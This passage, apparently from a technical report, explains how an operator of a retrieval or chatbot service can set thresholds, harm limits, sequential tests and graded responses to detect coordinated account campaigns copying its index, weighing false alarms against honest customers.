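Most detectors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more campaigns but flags more honest customers. The right threshold depends on how rare campaigns are and what the operator does to an account after an alarm.

### How many alarms are genuine

Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. If p is the share of accounts that belong to a campaign, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

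precision = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, and a detector flags 80% of colluding accounts and 1% of honest ones. If 50 accounts belong to a campaign, the detector will flag 40 of them and about 1,000 honest accounts, so its precision (the share of flagged accounts that are colluding) is 3.8%. If the campaign runs 1,000 accounts, the same detector will flag 800 of them and 990 honest ones, for a precision of 45%.

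The table shows how much better detectors would help.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision with 50 colluders | Precision with 1,000 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3.8% | 45% |
| 100% | 1% | 4.8% | 50% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 29% | 89% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 80% | 99% |

Catching every colluder barely changes the result. Cutting the false-positive rate changes it a great deal, because honest accounts are so much more numerous.

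The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare real cases are. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In Axelsson's example, a small site produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two break-ins. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are genuine.

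Axelsson also considers how many false alarms people will tolerate. Studies of staff in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggest that most stop trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. Axelsson found no such experiments in computer security. If the people who review query logs react the same way, they would stop trusting the detector in the example even if there were 1,000 colluders to find.

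The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that an account is honest. With 50 colluders, 99.99% of unflagged accounts are honest, compared with 99.95% of all accounts.

The false-positive rate also has to refer to a stated period. If the detector runs daily with a 1% false-positive rate and its false alarms fall on honest accounts at random, 26% of those accounts will set off at least one alarm within 30 days. In practice, the same unusual customers would probably set it off repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but some of them constantly.

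Testing whole weeks of traffic instead of single accounts changes the base rate. On the later weeks of chat traffic, the two-scale test from Khilar caught 86% of undiluted maths campaigns, with false alarms in 1.8% of weeks. At those rates, 84% of alarms would be genuine if one week in ten contained a campaign, but only 33% would be if one week in a hundred did. These figures are for distillation traffic in which colluders made up at least 14% of the accounts, and an operator facing a much smaller share of colluders could not expect the same detection rate.

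### Statistical thresholds and harm limits

The thresholds described so far are statistical, set at scores that legitimate traffic has rarely reached. A harm limit instead caps how much of the index any linked group of accounts may obtain, however ordinary its behaviour looks. The operator can set this limit in advance because it knows how many passages the index holds.

Suppose the invented service allows any linked group to retrieve 10% of the index, or 100,000 passages. The busiest honest accounts send 600 queries a month. An account at that rate whose queries follow general demand would retrieve about 5.5% of the index in a year, so the limit would not affect it. The invented campaign sends about 4,000 queries a day. If those queries return random passages, the campaign would reach 10% after about 10,500 queries by the coverage formula, which is on the third day. Without the limit, it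 would reach 70% by the end of the month.

This assumes that the operator has linked all 1,000 accounts. If it has linked only 300, those accounts will reach the limit on the ninth day. The other 700 will continue, and the campaign will still retrieve about 61% of the index. If the operator has linked the accounts only in groups of four that share a payment card, each group will retrieve about 0.5% of the index in the month and none will come near the limit.

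A tighter limit forces the copier to maintain more groups that the operator cannot connect. To reach 70% together, the copier's groups must number 12 with a limit of 10%, and 120 with a limit of 1%. But an average customer, who sends ten queries a day, would pass 1% after about three and a half months, so a limit that low would need exceptions or have to apply to a shorter period.

Even a 10% limit can flag large customers. A company with 200 accounts that each send ten queries a day would pass it on the tenth day. Counting only rare passages helps, since the company would take about 47 days to reach a tenth of those, while the campaign would still take under three. An alarm on such a company differs from an ordinary false positive because the company really has received a tenth of the index, and anyone who broke into its systems could take it. The operator can agree on a higher limit in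 the company's contract, a commercial decision that requires no statistics.

A limit on queries is easier to apply than one on passages. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), a study of extraction from multimodal RAG systems, argues that a query budget is more attractive because each further query gains the copier less. In six runs of 2,500 queries, the first 500 queries retrieved between 273 and 356 distinct items, and the last 500 only between 50 and 131. However, a generous budget protects little, since the copier makes the largest gains before reaching it. An operator who has logged passage identifiers can limit passages directly, without estimating how many passages a query will reveal.

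**Budgets for each document.** *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MURAG, a system that also sets a fixed limit, but on how many times each document can be used. MURAG gives each document a privacy budget that covers M uses and withdraws the document when they run out. Every query that the document matches closely enough counts as one use. The aim is differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much a system's answers can depend on any one document. With a privacy budget of ε, removing a document changes the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of e^ε. In the main experiments, ε was 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000, and M was 1, so a document became unavailable after a single use.

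The more popular a document is, the sooner it disappears. *From One Query to Many* calculates that if each query has a 1% chance of using a document, the document has an even chance of being gone after about 70 queries. At 25%, that takes fewer than three queries. The same calculation gives absurd results for the invented service, which handles a million queries a day. With M at 1, half of the popular passages would disappear within about 11 minutes and half of the rare ones within about 15 hours. Wu and colleagues designed their system for hundreds of queries and tested it partly on sets of 100 unrelated questions in which most documents came up only once or twice.

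Unlike a coverage limit, such budgets do little against enumeration, because a copier needs each passage only once. The survey also notes that the privacy guarantee requires the retrieved documents to stay hidden, so a service that displays its sources cannot offer it, though it can still use a coverage limit.

FactGate, the gateway for AI agents that Wu describes, comes closer to a harm limit because it adds up everything a task and its helpers have obtained. It keeps three totals: the values returned, the stored facts that the answer depended on, and what the outcome of the query reveals. In one example, a query for two fields of three products adds 6 to the first total, 12 to the second and 2 to the third. Asking for the two fields again in separate queries adds only 2 more, all to the third. A chatbot operator could similarly set one limit for passages that users see in full and a higher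 one for passages that the model has only summarised.

### Calibrating on past weeks

The operator sets a statistical threshold by scoring past traffic that it believes contained no campaign and taking a high percentile of the scores. Liu and colleagues used the 95th percentile. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator uses the 99th.

Setting a threshold from past scores requires many of them. Suppose the operator has one score for each of 24 past weeks. The strongest evidence a new week can provide is a score higher than all 24, which would happen by chance in one week out of 25, or 4% of the time. To use a threshold of 1%, the operator needs at least 99 past scores.

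To create more weeks from a short history, an operator has to resample whole weeks, keeping together all the accounts that were active in each one. This preserves the benign-coordination barrier. Mixing accounts from different weeks would break up the groups that the detector has to tolerate. The 300 students with an assignment due on Friday would be scattered across dozens of artificial weeks, none of which would contain a class. The highest group score in these weeks would be too low, which would make the threshold too low, and the next real class would set off an alarm.

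Khilar tested this in a simulation with strongly clustered legitimate users. When the thresholds came from shuffled accounts, a test that compares accounts with one another flagged 31% of harmless windows, and a test of the traffic as a whole flagged all of them. Setting the thresholds from whole past windows reduced the rate to 0.6%.

Thresholds calibrated on whole weeks of traffic can still raise too many false alarms if those weeks are out of date. Khilar set thresholds once, on early weeks of real chat traffic, and they fired on 12% of later benign weeks against a nominal rate of 1%. The later weeks contained more extreme individual users than any calibration week, and the mix of subjects had shifted away from the original reference.

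To correct for this, the operator regularly recalculates the threshold from recent weeks and compares every week with the traffic just before it. For example, the operator compares a week in March with February, and a calibration week from the previous October with September. Each score then measures how unusual a week was at the time. The table shows how these steps changed the false-positive rate in an early test with a nominal rate of 5%.

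| How Khilar set the threshold | Windows of 100 accounts | Windows of 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on early weeks | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| Repeatedly, from recent weeks | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Repeatedly, with each week compared with the weeks before it | 3.4% | 28.7% |

The method worked for small populations and failed for larger ones, which is discouraging for a service with 100,000 accounts. The choice of statistic also matters. At a nominal rate of 1% over whole weekly populations, the two-scale test had a false-positive rate of 0.7%, while the other detectors ranged from 2.9% to 14.2%. Khilar attributes this to the two-scale score being a ratio calculated within one group, so changes in the size or general subject of the traffic largely cancel out.

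The 17 later weeks give the fairest false-positive rates because they had no influence on the monitor's design. In those weeks, the three main versions had rates of 1.8% to 1.9%, against a nominal 1%. With a second embedding model, the rates were between 0% and 1.3%. Khilar advises operators to expect about twice the nominal rate. That is a sensible allowance for a monitor of this kind, but the traffic came from a general chatbot, so an operator of a retrieval index would have to measure its own rate.

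### How much a clean record proves

In one test on the development weeks, the hollowed monitor examined 960 benign windows and raised no false alarms. If the windows were independent, the operator could be fairly confident that the true false-positive rate was no higher than about 0.3%. A detector with a false-positive rate of r would then have a (1 − r)^960 chance of raising no false alarms, and that chance falls below 5% once r exceeds about 0.3%.

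But the 960 windows came from only 24 weeks. Windows from the same week contain the same news and deadlines, and often the same users, so if one harmless window raises no false alarm, the others probably won't either. If we instead count each week as one independent observation with probability r of a false alarm, the chance of seeing none in 24 weeks is (1 − r)^24, which does not fall below 5% until r reaches about 12%. Having no false alarms in 24 weeks is therefore compatible with a rate of one week in nine.

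The operator would need 299 clean weeks, or nearly six years, to rule out a false-positive rate above 1% with the same confidence. Scoring days instead of weeks would provide more observations, but neighbouring days also resemble each other, so 299 clean days would be weaker evidence than 299 clean weeks. A small operator will not know its false-positive rate precisely, so it should avoid automatic penalties that are fair only if the rate is very low.

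The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of weeks a detector runs. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, the chance of at least one in 16 weeks is 1 − 0.99^16, or 15%. At the 1.8% that Khilar measured, it is 25%. This agrees with the result on the later weeks, where a quarter of runs without a campaign produced an alarm within 16 weeks. Over a year at the same rate, the chance would be 61%.

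### Adding up evidence over time

A weekly test does not use evidence from earlier weeks. A campaign that comes close to the threshold ten weeks in a row never sets off an alarm, even though ten such weeks would be very unlikely without a campaign. Sequential tests accumulate evidence from week to week.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard sequential test in the 1940s. Each week, the operator calculates how many times more likely that week's score would be with a campaign than without one. The operator multiplies these weekly ratios together and raises an alarm when the product reaches about 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

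Suppose a detector fires in 27% of weeks with a campaign and 2% of weeks without one. Each week it fires multiplies the product by 27/2, or 13.5. Each quiet week, when it doesn't fire, multiplies the product by 73/98, or about 0.74. With α at 1%, the product has to reach 100. Two firings are enough with up to two quiet weeks, and three are enough with up to ten. A detector that misses the campaign in most weeks can therefore still reveal it.

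The average time this takes is approximately

expected delay = ln(1/α) ÷ D

Here D is the average amount that one week of the campaign adds to the natural logarithm of the product. It measures how much weeks with a campaign differ from weeks without one. The detector in the example has a D of about 0.5. With α at 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.6, so the expected delay is about nine weeks. If the copier behaves more like ordinary users and halves D, the delay doubles to about 18 weeks. Lowering α to 0.1% with D still at 0.5 increases the delay less, from about nine weeks to about 14.

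Khilar concludes that as long as some difference remains, imitation only delays an attacker's detection. That delay may be long enough to copy an index. The hypothetical campaign finishes in 30 days, long before the ninth week. If it took a year, it would have reached about 19% of the index after nine weeks, although D would probably also be lower because the campaign would send fewer queries each week. Sequential tests therefore suit slow campaigns, and a harm limit suits fast ones.

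Khilar also derives how much a patient campaign could gain against an ideal monitor, one that already knows which accounts to watch. If b is the share of honest queries that concern some subject, the campaign can send only about

√(2b(1 − b) × n × ln(1/α))

more queries on that subject than honest accounts would among a total of n. Suppose a tenth of honest queries in the invented service concern rarely used parts of the index. Among 120,400 queries, about 12,040 would ordinarily do so, and the campaign could add only about 316. No real monitor performs that well. But the calculation assumes nothing about the monitor except that it knows the accounts, which makes linking accounts valuable even when the links alone would not justify any action.

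**Conformal test martingales.** Wald's test requires the operator to know how likely each score is with and without a campaign, but operators rarely know how likely each score is during a campaign. Conformal test martingales need only past benign scores, and they limit the chance that the detector will ever raise a false alarm.

The method works like a series of bets against the claim that traffic is normal:

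1. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Each week, it ranks the new score among past benign scores. If the score is in the top 1%, its p-value is 0.01.
3. It multiplies the stake by a factor that depends on the p-value. One simple choice is 1/(2√p), which gives 5 for a p-value of 0.01, about 0.7 for a p-value of 0.5, and 0.5 for a p-value of 1.
4. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 100.

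The factor has to average 1 when traffic is normal for the bets to be fair. Someone who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Three weeks in a row in the top 1% would raise the stake from 1 to 125 and set off the alarm.

This guarantee is stronger than that of a weekly test, but it has drawbacks. The stake can grow only by a limited amount each week, because a score cannot rank higher than first. With the 320 past scores in Khilar's example, even an obvious campaign takes about three weeks to detect. The stake also shrinks in ordinary weeks. Under the simple rule above, it would typically fall below one ten-thousandth after a year, and a campaign that began then would take much longer to detect. The operator can avoid this by starting a new stake at intervals and dividing the 1% among the stakes. The guarantee also holds only if every ordering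 of the benign weeks was equally likely. Drift breaks that condition, so the scores need the same comparison with recent traffic as before.

Khilar compared a weekly threshold with a martingale on simulated distillation campaigns. With the two-scale test, the weekly threshold typically caught the undiluted maths campaign in the first week, and the martingale caught it in the third. By then, the campaign's answers had raised the score of a small model trained on them by 12.7 points instead of 8.8. In the development weeks, the weekly threshold took three weeks to catch the diluted campaign and the martingale took 15. In the later weeks, neither caught it within 16 weeks. Khilar did not run the martingale with the hollowed monitor, which copes best with dilution, and calls that result the most important number missing from the study.

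In the invented service, if the operator waited from the first week to the third, the campaign's coverage would rise from about a quarter of the index to 57%. An operator could use the weekly test to decide which accounts to examine, since a false alarm would waste only some staff time, and require the martingale's stronger evidence before doing anything that harms a customer.

### Extraction already in the history

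All of these methods assume that the past traffic was benign. If a campaign was already active during the calibration weeks, its scores raise the threshold, and the detector then misses the behaviour it should flag. The top 1% of past scores set a 99th-percentile threshold, so a campaign that accounts for more than 1% of all past scores determines the threshold. A longer history helps only if it brings the campaign's share below 1%.

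In Khilar's tests on the later weeks, when the calibration history contained extraction, the hollowed monitor's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the multi-group version's fell from 89% to zero. Khilar considers this the most serious threat to any of the detectors in the study.

The main remedy is to keep frozen copies of the reference traffic and thresholds from an earlier period and run them beside the current ones. A campaign that began after the copies were made cannot have affected them. In the development weeks, using a frozen reference raised the two-scale test's detection rate from 12% to 44%, but gave a false-positive rate of 5.2% because frozen references go out of date. An alarm from the frozen copy alone therefore justifies examining the recent history before trusting it, but not acting against accounts.

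Operators should also watch how their thresholds change, because a threshold that rises week after week could reflect either business growth or a growing campaign. Khilar tried to automate this check with a test that tracked the gap between the frozen and current scores, but the test caught only 3% of such campaigns, so a person has to look at the accounts behind the rise. When an investigation confirms a campaign, the operator should remove its accounts from the history and recalculate everything that depends on that history, including the list of rare passages.

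A harm limit avoids this problem because it does not depend on past behaviour. The same limit of 100,000 passages applies to slow and fast campaigns, provided the operator can link the accounts and has kept its records.

### Combining signals

An operator with several weak signals can reach a useful precision by flagging only accounts that trigger more than one. The table compares rules for the invented service, using two detectors that each have a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The third row assumes that the detectors err independently. The last row assumes that some honest behaviour sets off both detectors, so 0.2% of honest accounts trigger both.

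| Rule | Colluders flagged, of 1,000 | Honest accounts flagged, of 99,000 | Precision with 1,000 colluders | Precision with 50 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 800 | 990 | 45% | 3.8% |
| Either of two | 960 | 1,970 | 33% | 2.4% |
| Both, independent errors | 640 | 10 | 98% | 76% |
| Both, some shared errors | 640 | 198 | 76% | 14% |

Requiring both signals misses another 160 colluders but removes nearly all the false alarms, if the errors are independent. Even a small overlap in the honest users they flag undoes much of that gain, so the operator should combine signals that honest users set off for different reasons. Near-duplicate queries and a shared network address are a poor pair, whatever the similarity cut-off, because a class of students produces both. A shared payment card and a high proportion of rare passages are probably a better pair, because families set off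 only the first and historians only the second.

The operator can check whether the signals' errors are independent by counting how many known honest accounts trigger each pair. If each signal in a pair flags 1% of these accounts and about 0.01% trigger both, the errors are close to independent. With fewer than about 10,000 honest accounts, the operator would expect less than one such overlap and could not tell.

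A combined rule also has to be calibrated as a whole, because ten detectors that each have a 1% false-positive rate can together flag up to 10% of honest accounts if any one of them can raise an alarm. The multi-group monitor scores up to 20 groups, each of which could trigger a false alarm. Its threshold likewise has to allow for all of them, and in the later weeks this made it miss diluted campaigns that the hollowed monitor caught. Khilar recommends running the two monitors side by side.

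### Matching the response to the cost of a mistake

The precision a response requires depends on how much harm it would do to an honest customer. If a response does harm C when the account is honest and brings benefit G when the account belongs to a campaign, it is worth taking when the probability that the account belongs to a campaign exceeds C/(C + G). The table applies this rule to five responses, using invented values for C and G.

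| Response | Cost if the account is honest | Gain if it is a colluder's | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in more detail | Almost nothing | Small | Almost any suspicion |
| Slow the account | $1 | $20 | 5% |
| Verify identity | $5 | $40 | 11% |
| Have a person review it | $10 | $40 | 20% |
| Ban | $500 | $50 | 91% |

With 50 colluders in the service, one alarm from the detector at the start of this section means a 3.8% chance that the account is a colluder's, which justifies only closer logging. With 1,000 colluders, the chance is 45%, which justifies every response except a ban. A ban would also need a second, independent signal or a reviewer's confirmation. An operator's figures will differ, but the order of the responses is likely to be similar in most services, because a banned honest customer loses the whole service and a copier loses only one of many accounts.

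Published figures on wrongful bans are scarce. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 bans overturned. The July edition counts 11.4 million bans in the following six months, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. These figures cover every kind of violation, not only distillation, so they do not measure how well any detector described here performs. The overturned bans also exclude honest users who lost an account and never appealed. Still, 42,000 reversals in half a year show that an operator who bans accounts on this scale needs a working appeals process.

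Slowing an account seems gentler, but an honest user may not know about it and so cannot object. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports a similar dispute about requests that Anthropic rejected or downgraded over national security concerns. After complaints, the company said it would tell users when this happened. An operator that slows accounts without notice during an investigation reveals less to a copier. To limit the harm to other users, it could set an end date for each slowdown and, once the investigation is over, give the reason to any customer who asks.

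Anthropic, for example, matches its response to suspected distillation to the strength of the evidence. According to its September report, the company blocks requests and bans the accounts behind them when it is confident that the requests belong to a campaign. Weaker signs of abuse, such as possible resale of access or use from an unsupported country, can lead to an identity check instead, and accounts that fail the check lose access.

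According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and a phone with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who represents an organisation also provides its legal name, address and registration number. Users get several attempts because a blurry photo or an expired document can cause a failure, and they can then ask for help or appeal a ban. Another company, Persona, collects and holds the images.

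The identity check takes most honest customers a few minutes, but it is a larger obstacle for those without the right documents. Anthropic does not accept student cards or digital IDs, so some of the 300 students in the earlier example might be unable to pass. The burden on a copier grows with the number of accounts, because a thousand accounts require a thousand sets of documents or convincing forgeries.

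An account that passes the check may still be used to copy the index, either by its real owner or by someone who stole it after the owner was verified. The operator should therefore keep counting the passages that a verified account retrieves, and keep applying the harm limit to any group it belongs to.
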